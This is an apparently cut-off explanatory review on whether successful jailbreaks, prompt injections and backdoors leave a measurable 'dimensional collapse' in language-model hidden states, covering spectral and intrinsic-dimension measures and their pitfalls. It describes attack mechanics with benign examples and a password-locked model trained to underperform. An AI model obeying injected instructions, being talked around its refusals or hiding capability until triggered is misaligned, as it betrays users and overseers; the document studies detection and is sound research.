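# Whether adversarial takeover of a language model looks like dimensional collapse in its hidden states

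## The claim, the attacks and the hidden states

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Developers train these models to follow users' instructions and to refuse some requests, and attackers look for ways around that training. As a model processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers, called internal activations, and these change when an attack succeeds. One hypothesis is that this change is a collapse. The simplest version is that a model under an attacker's control represents fewer things at once than it does in normal operation, so its activations occupy fewer dimensions.

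The intuition is that a model has to keep several considerations in mind to refuse a request sensibly, such as what the user asked for, what harm could follow and how else one might read the words. An attack that fixes the model on a single role or goal might crowd out other considerations. If each consideration had its own direction in activation space, the model would then use fewer directions. This argument depends heavily on that assumption, since a model could also represent many considerations along a few shared directions.

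The closest thing to a direct test is *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026), which compared normal with attacked inputs in six models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. It reported a "topological compression" under attack and described "a collapse in geometric complexity". Whether this finding supports the claim that takeover looks like dimensional collapse depends on which activations one collects, what one measures, and whether the attacked model did what the attacker wanted.

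### Hidden states and point clouds

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention step, which carries information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Both steps add their output to the vector already there, and interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its residual-stream vector after that layer's additions. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, two models that recur in this research, have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 hidden states.

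A hidden state is a single point in a space with 4,096 axes. A single point has zero dimensions, so a collapse can only be measured across a set of points. Many hidden states from the same layer form a point cloud, which may extend in only a few of the available directions, much as a sheet of paper in a room extends in two directions out of three. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo et al., 2024) reports that the clouds measured in five models had an intrinsic dimension (the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally) on the order of ten. A collapse would therefore start from perhaps a few tens of dimensions rather than 4,096.

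Researchers must choose which points go into the cloud. This choice is easy for an image classifier, because each image yields one vector per layer. A prompt yields one vector per token at each layer, so Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, begin their treatment of language models by asking which dimension to estimate.

The most common cloud consists of the last token's hidden state from each of many prompts. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token can draw on the whole prompt, and Cheng and colleagues add that the model predicts the next word from that token alone. Fay and colleagues use this cloud too. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, instead used all the tokens within one prompt, with prompts of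 1,024 tokens, so each prompt has its own dimension. A cloud can also be limited to one class. Schulte and Rügamer did this for categories of photographs, and in work on attacks the classes might be refused and answered requests. Finally, the points can be differences between hidden states from two runs of the model. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, recorded the last token's hidden state after the model had read the user's task and again after it had also read a retrieved document, then studied the differences.

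We can infer little about the dimension of one of these clouds from the dimension of another. Suppose that hidden states had three numbers instead of 4,096, and that the last-token states of a hundred ordinary prompts were scattered in all three directions. Suppose also that adding the same injected sentence to every prompt moves each of these states five units along the first axis. The attacked cloud keeps its shape, so its dimension is still three. Every difference between an attacked state and its ordinary counterpart is the vector (5, 0, 0), so the cloud of differences is a single point, with dimension zero. From the same hundred pairs of runs, a researcher who measured the attacked cloud would report no change, while one who measured the differences would report a total collapse. The states of the tokens within each prompt could lie along a line or fill the space without affecting either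 result.

In real models, too, the dimensions of the two kinds of cloud can move in opposite directions. Shuffling the words of a text destroys its grammar and most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary. Cheng and colleagues gave their models intact and shuffled 20-token sequences and found that, in the middle layers, the last-token cloud had a lower dimension for the shuffled text. Viswanathan and colleagues looked at the tokens within single prompts and found that the dimension rose as they shuffled more. They then built both kinds of cloud from one corpus with one model, Llama 3 8B, and the dimensions still moved in opposite directions. Their explanation is less secure than the result, because it uses weak shared meaning among last tokens to explain a high dimension in one case and a low dimension in another. The result still complicates the collapse hypothesis, because some automatically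 generated jailbreak strings look like gibberish, and such a string might lower the dimension of one cloud and raise that of the other whether or not the model obeyed.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. For example, developers might train a bookshop's AI assistant never to give away the ending of a detective novel. The assistant refuses when a customer asks for the murderer's name. The customer then asks for a short scene in which two readers discuss the last chapter, and the assistant writes one that includes the name. Both requests have the same goal, but the second presents it as a request for fiction.

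In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the morning's messages, and one message tells the assistant to write a poem about cheese instead. If the assistant writes the poem, the attack has worked, even though it harms nobody. Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish prompt injection, where the problem is the instruction's source, from jailbreaking, where the problem is its intent. They call the model's departure from the user's task "task drift".

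A backdoor is planted earlier, during training. Someone trains the model to show a behaviour only when the input contains a trigger, for instance to answer in rhyme whenever a message contains the word "periwinkle". Unlike jailbreaks and injections, which leave the model's weights alone and may add hundreds of words to the input, a backdoor changes the weights and may need only one word, so clean and triggered inputs can be almost the same text. These differences affect any geometric comparison. Fay and colleagues studied a backdoor that works in the opposite direction from the rhyming example. They trained two models to underperform until a password appears, so the trigger restores normal behaviour.

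### Attacked inputs and takeovers

A takeover is an attack that succeeds, so that the model pursues the attacker's goal. Attacks often fail, and if the model refuses or ignores the attacker's instruction, the user remains in control. Runs therefore fall into four groups, according to whether the input contained an attack and whether the model pursued the attacker's goal.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, filled all four. They took 100 harmful goals from a public benchmark, gave each to Llama 3.1 8B once plainly and once inside a jailbreak wrapper, and had a second model judge the replies.

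| | Goal not followed | Goal followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 95 | 5 |
| Wrapped request | 73 | 27 |

Comparing clean with attacked inputs means comparing the rows of this table. In the lower row, 73 of the 100 points come from failed attacks, so the dimension of that cloud mostly reflects failed attacks. The rows also differ in wording and length, which can move hidden states for reasons unrelated to control. Many studies put harmless prompts in the clean row, so the subject matter differs too.

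To isolate the effect of takeover, one has to compare the 27 successes with the 73 failures in the lower row. The two groups may still differ in their text, because some goals and some wrappers succeed more often than others. Group size also matters, because 27 points can span at most 26 directions around their mean, while 73 points can span up to 72. Anyone counting directions must therefore first cut the groups to the same size.

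The two comparisons can give opposite results. Luo and colleagues trained a score on the model's attention patterns to tell harmful prompts from safe ones. Given one harmful and one benign plain request, it ranked the harmful one higher 94 percent of the time. But among wrapped harmful requests, it ranked a successful attack above a failed one only 22 percent of the time, well below chance. A readout trained on outcomes from the same internal features got the order right 93 percent of the time, so the features did contain information about success. These figures are for a harmfulness score, not a dimension, but a dimension that separates clean from attacked inputs could also mislead about which attacks succeed.

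For prompt injection, the evidence concerns hidden states more directly. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained classifiers on differences in hidden states between runs, and these separated clean from injected documents almost perfectly. But the distance between the model's states before and after the document was similar for injections it carried out and those it didn't, so the shift they detected seems to come from reading an instruction rather than following it.

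Fay and colleagues sorted injected prompts into executed, refused and ignored. For small neighbourhoods of difference vectors, they compared the variance outside the main direction with the variance along it. In the early layers, clean inputs showed the wider spread. Around the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, executed and ignored injections spread out more than clean inputs, while refused ones spread out less. On this measure, the runs that look collapsed in the middle layers are refusals. This is close to the reverse of the claim that takeover looks like collapse, but expansion does not identify takeover either, because ignored injections also expand.

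*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) adds a smaller piece of evidence for the same conclusion. It compares which features (learned patterns that can be read off the activations) are active in a clean prompt, a failed attack and a successful attack. The failed attack looks much like the clean prompt, while the successful one activates a dense block of features at layer 10 that is nearly absent from the other two. Although the comparison uses very few prompts, and more active features need not mean more dimensions, the result is hard to reconcile with a model that represents less.

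Other researchers have looked for differences between successful and failed attacks. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and trained probes, small classifiers that read hidden states, to predict which attempts would succeed. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that a single axis in the last token's hidden state, before the model starts writing, orders successes and failures correctly about 97 percent of the time. Success therefore leaves a trace in the hidden states, but these probes measure position along a direction, and a cloud of hidden states can move along a direction without losing dimensions.

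### Five senses of collapse, three readings

Researchers have used "collapse" and its near-synonyms for at least five different changes in a point cloud:

- Lower effective rank: the cloud's variance gathers in fewer directions.
- Lower intrinsic dimension: fewer coordinates suffice to describe the cloud locally, even where it lies on a curved surface.
- Stronger anisotropy: the hidden states point in more similar directions.
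- Neural collapse: late in a classifier's training, each class shrinks towards a single point and the class means form a symmetric figure.
- Topological compression: the cloud has fewer loops, which form at larger distances between points and last longer.

A cloud of hidden states can collapse in one sense while expanding in another. Fay and colleagues found that clouds produced under attack generally had fewer loops than clean ones, but that the points in them were further apart.

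Suppose a study finds that hidden states have a lower dimension, by one stated definition, in runs that ended in takeover. That finding would still allow three readings. One is that the loss of dimensions causes the takeover. If so, removing dimensions from an unattacked model should make it easier to control, and restoring them during an attack should make the model refuse again. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) provides evidence against this reading, with experiments in which projecting hidden states into fewer dimensions protects models against some jailbreaks.

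If the loss of dimensions is a symptom, the takeover causes it. Once the model has settled on the attacker's goal, it may have less left to represent, which would narrow its hidden states. The narrowing should then come after that point, and preventing it should not change the model's behaviour. A symptom could still be useful for detecting attacks if it appeared early enough and did not appear in refusals.

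The remaining possibility is that the loss is an artifact of the data or the measure. For example, the wrapped prompts may all share a template, or one group may contain fewer points. The loss would also be an artifact if the attack's wording lowered the dimension but the attack took over the model by some other route. Matching the prompts for format, length and subject should make an artifact shrink or vanish. Formatting alone can have a large effect. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) compares models before and after safety training and finds that an unmatched chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is to speak, inflated the measured rank of the change by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9.

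## Effective rank, participation ratio and anisotropy

Most studies that count the dimensions of a point cloud start from its variance. The n hidden states, each a list of d numbers, are first centred by subtracting their mean from every one, which moves the middle of the cloud to the origin. Each entry of the d-by-d covariance matrix C is then the product of two coordinates, averaged over all the centred points. The diagonal entries are the variances of single coordinates, and the others show which coordinates rise and fall together.

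The variance of the cloud along any unit vector u is uᵀCu. The first eigenvector of C is the direction with the most variance, and the first eigenvalue, λ₁, is the variance along it. The second eigenvalue, λ₂, is the largest variance along any direction at right angles to the first, and so on. For example, if two coordinates each have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, the eigenvalues are 3, along the diagonal on which both coordinates rise together, and 1, along the diagonal perpendicular to it. The list of eigenvalues is called the covariance spectrum. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, here 4, and dividing each by that total gives its share p, here 0.75 and 0.25.

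### Four ways to count directions

If ten eigenvalues were equal and all the rest were zero, it would be natural to say that the cloud had ten dimensions. Real spectra tail off gradually, so a researcher has to decide how much a small eigenvalue should count. The ordinary rank of the matrix counts every eigenvalue above zero in full, which for noisy data usually just returns the largest number the sample allows. Four softer counts are in common use:

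- Stable rank: the sum of the eigenvalues over the largest one, Σλ / λ₁.
- Participation ratio: the squared sum over the sum of squares, (Σλ)² / Σλ².
- Effective rank: the exponential of the entropy of the shares, exp(−Σ p ln p).
- 95 percent component count: how many eigenvalues, starting from the largest, it takes to reach 95 percent of the total.

The four measures differ widely for a cloud with one eigenvalue of 10 and a hundred of 1, which add up to 110. The stable rank is 110/10, or 11. The squares add up to 100 + 100 = 200, so the participation ratio is 110²/200, or 60.5. The large eigenvalue's share of the total is 1/11 and each small one's is 1/110, so the entropy is (1/11) ln 11 + (10/11) ln 110 = 4.49 and the effective rank is e^4.49, or about 89. Reaching 95% of the total, which is 104.5, takes the large eigenvalue and 95 of the small ones, so the component count is 96.

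The gaps arise because the formulas weight large and small eigenvalues differently. Stable rank depends only on the largest share. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so the leading one, with 9 percent of the variance, supplies half of the denominator. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) explains the ratio with two random draws. If each direction is drawn with a probability equal to its share of the variance, the chance of drawing the same one twice is one over the participation ratio. Entropy weights each share by its logarithm, so the small eigenvalues affect the result much more. The component count depends on how many small eigenvalues there are, and it would still be 96 if the leading eigenvalue were 1 instead of 10.

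Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions from the same data. If the worked spectrum describes a model's hidden states on clean inputs, an attack might triple the leading eigenvalue to 30, or it might leave seventy equal eigenvalues and reduce the rest to zero.

| Measure | Clean: 10 and a hundred 1s | Attacked: 30 and a hundred 1s | Attacked: seventy 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 11 | 4.3 | 70 |
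| Participation ratio | 60.5 | 16.9 | 70 |
| Effective rank | 89 | 59 | 70 |
| 95 percent component count | 96 | 95 | 67 |

When the leading eigenvalue triples, the participation ratio falls by nearly three quarters, while the component count barely changes. With seventy equal eigenvalues, the measures even move in opposite directions, with stable rank and participation ratio rising while effective rank and the component count fall. A claim of collapse under attack therefore means little unless it specifies which measure fell.

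The name of a measure doesn't always show how it was calculated. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (Truong and Phan, 2026) and *Differential Functionalism* both call the participation ratio "effective rank". *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) squares the eigenvalues before computing the stable rank, which gives 2 instead of 11 on the worked spectrum. *MLoRA* (2026) takes the entropy over singular values, which for a centred data matrix are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the values more even, so the effective rank of the worked spectrum rises from 89 to almost 100. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) reports two entropy-based ranks, one from uncentred singular values and one from squared singular values after centring and rescaling. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) divides both effective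 rank and participation ratio by the largest value the data allow, so its figures are fractions between zero and one. These choices are all valid, but numbers from different studies are rarely comparable as a result.

### Anisotropy and the position of the mean

The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen pairs of hidden states, which is near 0 when their directions are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) adds a second measure, the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors. Both measures depend on where the hidden states lie relative to the origin, while the covariance spectrum describes only how they spread around their mean.

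Hidden states can be anisotropic and still have a high participation ratio. Suppose they form a round cloud with a variance of 1 in each of 100 dimensions, and their mean has a squared length of 100. Two such states have an average dot product of 100 and squared lengths of about 200, so their mean cosine similarity is about 0.5, which is clearly anisotropic. Yet the centred cloud has a hundred equal eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 100, the highest possible. Without centring, the mean adds 100 to the eigenvalue along its own direction, which gives one eigenvalue of 101 and ninety-nine of 1, and the participation ratio drops to 200²/10,300, or about 3.9.

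A set of points can also vary in few dimensions without being anisotropic. For example, points scattered evenly around the origin within a plane have a participation ratio of 2 and a mean cosine similarity of zero. Uncentred measures can mislead when studying attacks. An injected sentence that adds the same large vector to every hidden state raises the mean cosine similarity and lowers the uncentred participation ratio, but doesn't change the centred one.

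The vocabulary varies here too. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) contrasts cosine similarity with IsoScore, which measures how evenly a cloud uses its dimensions and does not change when the mean moves. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) defines anisotropy as the leading direction's share of the uncentred total. This share is one over the uncentred stable rank, so strong anisotropy and low stable rank are the same thing under that definition.

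Researchers disputed for some years whether transformers have to be anisotropic. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) recounts the first stage of the dispute. Researchers had found that hidden states lie in a narrow cone, and took this as a sign that models waste most of their space. Others then found that the states form clusters that are isotropic when examined separately, and that in BERT, an early language model, two large coordinates shared by nearly all hidden states were enough to make every cosine high. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found anisotropy in language models whose training objectives should have spared them the effects of rare tokens, a common explanation for anisotropy, and also in transformers that process other kinds of data. However, Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not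 Inherent to Transformers*, found that the larger models of the Pythia family have isotropic embedding spaces. This counterexample refutes the strict claim that transformers must be anisotropic, but doesn't explain why so many others are.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) studies token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before any layer has run. It attributes their anisotropy to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which gives rare tokens larger steps than frequent ones. The steps then fail to cancel, and the mean embedding drifts away from the origin. In the smaller experiments, making all tokens share one step-size correction raised an isotropy score from 0.10–0.44 to 0.83–0.98 on a scale of 0 to 1. The mean vector shrank from more than 60 percent of the average embedding's length to 3 percent or less. This is strong evidence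 about embeddings, but hidden states are computed by the many layers that follow and need not behave the same way.

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that in ten models the gradients of early training, which determine how the weights change, concentrate along the directions in which the activations already vary most. The concentration was often at least ten times that in comparison directions, and it weakened later in training. They infer that anisotropy takes hold early and then persists. This fits their data, but they did not change the gradients to see whether the anisotropy went away. Anisotropy is very common but not inevitable. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports mean cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.99 between random hidden states at certain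 layers of the models it covers. A value of 0.95 in an attacked model therefore can't be interpreted without the value for the same model and layer on clean inputs.

### A few very large coordinates

Much of what looks like low dimension in language models comes from a few very large values in the hidden states. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives the standard definition, under which a model has massive activations if the largest value in its hidden states exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. There are typically fewer than ten of them, according to the summary in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They occur at fixed coordinates, hardly depend on the input, and often appear on the first token, full stops or line breaks.

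Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved a lower bound on how far one such token dominates the spectrum of a single prompt. Let M be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The leading direction of the uncentred cloud then holds at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. If M is 99 times R, one direction holds at least 99 percent and the stable rank is at most 1.01, whatever the remaining tokens encode. The team also tested this in Llama 3 8B by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token. The entropy of the spectrum then stayed at roughly 0.5 bits through the middle layers instead of falling to 0.02, so almost all of the prompt's apparent compression had come from one token.

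This may explain a conflict between two other measurements. Chakraborty and colleagues pooled all the tokens of 100 prompts and found that participation ratio and effective rank were lowest in the middle layers of all eight models. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) used only the last token of each sentence and found that the participation ratio in Llama 3 rose towards the middle layers before falling again. Only the pooled data include the first tokens. Centring wouldn't remove their effect, because a few extreme points barely move the mean of a large sample but still dominate its variance.

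Leaving out the first token is not always enough either. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured clouds at content positions (the tokens that carry a request's text) before and after standardising them (dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation).

| Model | Variance in the largest coordinate | Participation ratio, raw | Participation ratio, standardised |
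|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 43 | 94 |

By the raw figures, two of these models already use only one dimension in normal operation, so they cannot collapse further. A participation ratio of 1.5 is possible only if the leading direction holds at least two thirds of the variance. That is twice the share held by Llama's largest coordinate alone, so other coordinates must vary in step with it. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found the same split between models. Those with very large activations in their middle layers needed one or two components to reach 50 to 90 percent of the variance there, and the others needed hundreds.

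A drawback of standardising is that it gives a coordinate that barely varies the same weight as one the model uses heavily. It can also conflict with the other common correction, removing the coordinates that cause the problem. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the refusal direction lay closer to a set of moral concepts than control directions did, and got opposite answers from the two corrections. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that, for such a cloud, the hidden states should be taken from a different token position rather than corrected in a better way.

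The participation ratio depends heavily on which token is measured. At the last control token before the model's reply, where the decision to refuse can be read off, Llama's large coordinate no longer distorts the measurement, but the cloud is narrow for a different reason. Its participation ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models without any attack. In the three models where Reblitz-Richardson measured both positions, the ratio was 2.6 to 9.4 times higher at content positions in the same texts. Many attack studies read the control token, so they start from about ten dimensions. A study that read clean prompts at a word and attacked prompts at the control token would find a large collapse unrelated to the attack.

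Large coordinates, like anisotropy, depend on training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a model of 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimiser, that lacks the usual outliers. In a small GPT model studied by Fahradyan and colleagues, the large coordinates that make a spectrum look collapsed also seem to make the model more robust. When they set its four largest activations to zero, the share of predictions that survived tiny adversarial changes to the input vectors fell from 59 to 2 percent, compared with 57 percent when they zeroed four at random. Zeroing the largest four also cut the model's ordinary accuracy by more than half, so it damaged the model in general, and tiny numerical changes are very different from a jailbreak.

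### Sample size

The measured participation ratio also depends on the number of points, n. Its denominator, the sum of squared eigenvalues, equals the average squared dot product over all pairs of points, including each point paired with itself. For isotropic data with unit variance in d dimensions, the squared dot product is about d for two different points and about d² for a point paired with itself. Of the n² pairs, n are self-pairs, so the denominator is about d + d²/n. The numerator is d², so the measured participation ratio is about dn/(d + n) instead of d.

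For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, this formula gives 191 with 200 points and 1,344 with 2,000 points, though the true value is 4,096 in both cases. Chun and colleagues derived a more general law for data that need not be isotropic. When every coordinate is recorded, as is possible in a language model, the reciprocal of the measured value is about 1/n plus the reciprocal of the true value. The law assumes points of similar length and fairly large numbers, but it is accurate enough to illustrate the effect of sample size on attack data. Suppose that the 27 successful and the 73 failed attacks in Luo and colleagues' experiment both had a true participation ratio of 50. The measured values would be about 18 for the successes and 30 for the failures, and a reader who ignored the difference in sample size would wrongly conclude that takeover removes 40 percent of the dimensions.

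Small samples also make real differences look smaller. With 100 points per group, clouds whose true values are 50 and 500 would measure about 33 and 83, so a tenfold difference would look like a 2.5-fold one. The bias shrinks when the true value is small compared with the sample size. For example, a cloud with ten dimensions measures 9.5 at 200 points.

Cutting the groups to the same size removes the false difference between equal clouds, but the values stay too low. Chun and colleagues largely correct this by leaving the self-pairs out of the averages. Their estimator handles centring in the same way. A slight bias remains because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not exactly unbiased. They tested the estimator on last-token states from Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The ordinary estimate rose as they added sentences, while the corrected one stayed nearly level.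 With only a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low at every layer but still rose and fell at roughly the right layers. The ordinary estimate can therefore be used to compare layers when the sample is small, but not to compare groups of unequal size.

Noise has the opposite effect. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), each point is an average over several contexts and has some leftover error. This error spreads about equally over all directions, which inflates the participation ratio, and its size varied by a factor of 700 between the models compared. The paper splits the contexts into two halves, computes each point once from each half, and uses the covariance between the halves, in which independent errors cancel. A hidden state from a single fixed prompt has no such error, but averages over paraphrases or tokens do.

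Reblitz-Richardson recommends judging a participation ratio against references instead of a fixed threshold. One reference is the ceiling of n − 1 directions for n points, and another is the ratio after shuffling each coordinate separately across the texts, which keeps each coordinate's variance but destroys the correlations between coordinates. The narrow control-token clouds reached only 4 to 8 percent of their shuffled values, so a shortage of points cannot explain their narrowness. Reblitz-Richardson also warns against the usual bootstrap, which redraws points with replacement to get an error bar. Duplicated points add no new directions, so the redrawn clouds always look too narrow.

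### What a spectrum leaves out

The four spectral counts don't measure how tightly points cluster, even when they are computed correctly on a large, well-matched sample. All four stay the same when the whole cloud shrinks by half. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, using embeddings of model-written metaphors on twelve topics. Metaphors about time were among the most alike, since four in five compared time to a river. But time was one of the two most varied topics by effective rank and participation ratio, because the small differences that remained pointed in many directions. If takeover made a model's hidden states bunch together in this way, a spectral measure could show an expansion.

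The measures also don't depend on which directions the cloud occupies. *Geometric Stability* (2026) points out that the participation ratio depends only on the eigenvalues, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. An attacked cloud could replace all ten of the clean cloud's directions with new ones and keep the same score.

Variance is also a poor guide to information. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, some models kept only two principal components at a certain layer, but the discarded low-variance directions still carried the identity of the language. *Style or Content?* (2026) reports that, in classifiers of writing style, the amount of a text's content a probe could recover changed a great deal with the training data, while effective rank and participation ratio stayed close to 1. Among the eight models of Chakraborty and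 colleagues, those with lower participation ratios did better at completing symbolic patterns (a correlation of −0.79, from very few models). Fewer dimensions by these measures therefore do not imply fewer considerations, which is the intuition behind the collapse hypothesis.

Spectral measures can also overcount the dimensions of curved data. Each eigenvalue belongs to a straight direction, so these measures count the flat directions that a cloud spreads into. Points spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2, although one angle is enough to locate any of them. The overcount can be much larger for other curves. Let t run around the circle and give each point the hundred coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 50t, sin 50t. The coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the participation ratio and the effective rank are both 100, even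 though t alone locates every point. When variance is uneven, the participation ratio can instead be too low. A flat sheet with variances of 100 and 1 has a participation ratio of 1.02, though locating a point on it takes two numbers. Attacks that bend or straighten a curved cloud could therefore change its spectral dimension without changing the number of coordinates needed to describe it.

One way round this is to measure the spectrum locally, on patches small enough to be nearly flat. Chun and colleagues compute their corrected participation ratio inside a small ball around each point and average the results. On artificial curved data with added noise, this recovered the true number of coordinates as the balls shrank, while a popular estimator based on nearest neighbours greatly overestimated it. The method needs at least four points in every ball, and hidden states from a few hundred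 prompts may be too sparse for that when the balls are small enough to be nearly flat.

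## Intrinsic dimension and what its estimators measure

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within its neighbourhood of the cloud. A flat watch spring is a wire wound into a spiral, here with 20 turns spaced 1 millimetre apart. Points scattered evenly along the wire spread about equally in two directions, so their participation ratio is close to 2. But one number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate any of them, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

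Intrinsic dimension is usually defined by how fast the number of neighbours around a point grows with the radius. Within a tenth of a millimetre of a point on the spring, all the neighbours lie on the same stretch of wire, so doubling the radius doubles their number. On a sheet, doubling the radius multiplies the number by 4, and in d dimensions by 2^d. Formally, if μ(r) is the share of the cloud within distance r of a point, the pointwise dimension at that point is the limit of log μ(r) / log r as r shrinks to zero.

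Nobody can take that limit with a finite sample, and the dimension may be different at larger radii. Around a point halfway out on the spring, increasing the radius from 4 to 8 millimetres takes in many turns of the wire and roughly quadruples the number of neighbours, so the spring looks two-dimensional. Noise has a similar effect at very small radii. If measurement error scatters the points by a hundredth of a millimetre, it gives the wire a thickness, and neighbourhoods smaller than that thickness also look two-dimensional.

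### Three estimators

The maximum-likelihood estimator turns the counting idea into a formula. Let T₁, T₂, ..., Tₖ be the distances from one point to its k nearest neighbours, and assume that the cloud is evenly dense out to Tₖ. The k − 1 closer neighbours are then scattered evenly through a d-dimensional ball of radius Tₖ. Since volume grows as the radius to the power d, each of them has probability u^d of lying within distance uTₖ of the point. Its distance as a fraction of Tₖ therefore has probability density d·u^(d−1).

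Writing uᵢ = Tᵢ/Tₖ, the log-likelihood of the observed distances is (k − 1) ln d + (d − 1) Σ ln uᵢ. Setting its derivative with respect to d to zero gives the estimate:

d = (k − 1) / Σ ln(Tₖ/Tᵢ)

Suppose a point's five nearest neighbours lie at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Dividing the largest distance by each of the other four and taking natural logarithms gives 0.69, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.11, which add up to 1.38, so the estimate is 4/1.38, or 2.9. If the four closer neighbours had been almost as far away as the fifth, the estimate would have been higher, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. Researchers then average the estimates over all the points.

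TwoNN, short for two nearest neighbours, uses only the ratio ρ = T₂/T₁ at each point, so it needs even density over a much smaller region. On average, ln ρ is 1/d, so the estimate is the number of points divided by the sum of ln ρ. For five points with ratios of 1.02, 1.05, 1.10, 1.20 and 1.50, the logarithms sum to 0.752 and the estimate is 5/0.752, or 6.7. Changing the last ratio from 1.50 to 1.15 raises the estimate to 10.3, so a handful of points is far too few for a reliable estimate.

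If the ratios are independent, the standard error of TwoNN is roughly the dimension divided by the square root of the number of points. For a true dimension of 20, the standard error is about 3.8 for the 27 successful attacks and 2.3 for the 73 failures in Luo and colleagues' experiment. Estimates of 16 for the successes and 22 for the failures would therefore be compatible with no difference.

Gride, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours. It compares a point's distances to two neighbours, usually the n-th and the 2n-th, and with n = 1 it is the same as TwoNN. In wide neighbourhoods, the estimate depends on how much further out one must go to double the number of neighbours. If the 64th neighbour is 7 percent further away than the 32nd, then 1.07^d is about 2 and d is about 10. Wider neighbourhoods reduce the effect of noise, but the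 density must then be even over a larger region, and on the watch spring they would soon reach the next turn of the wire. A Gride estimate should therefore be reported with its neighbourhood size.

All three estimators depend only on ratios of distances, so shifting, rotating or uniformly shrinking a cloud leaves them unchanged. These changes don't affect the participation ratio either. All three estimators also give values that are too low in high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer show on artificial data that, for TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator, this shortfall grows steeply with the true dimension. A real difference between two high-dimensional clouds can therefore look much smaller than it is.

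### The usual profile across layers

In most language models, the estimates rise through the early layers, peak in the middle and fall towards the output. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) measured about 1,800 hidden states per layer in six models from three families. The highest TwoNN estimate was between 19 and 22 in every model, although hidden states ranged in length from 768 to 2,048 numbers. The maximum-likelihood estimates peaked at between 23 and 30 and fell to between 11 and 17 at the last layer.

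Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 28 models and estimated intrinsic dimension at the last token of each prompt. Most of their estimates lay between 5 and 37. The rise and fall across layers was clearest in the vectors that the feed-forward networks add to the residual stream, while the hidden states changed more smoothly. In most models the estimates peaked at about the layer where the correct answer could first be read off, then fell. Joshi and colleagues describe this as a correlation and do not claim that compression produces the decision.

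Dimension thus normally falls in the later layers. The content of an ordinary prompt can also lower it. Joshi and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt generally lowered the estimate at the last layer. A jailbreak that contains many examples of compliance might lower the estimate for the same reason, whether or not the model complies.

### The Lipschitz objection

Schulte and Rügamer argue that these profiles cannot show the true intrinsic dimension of the hidden states. Their argument rests on four premises:

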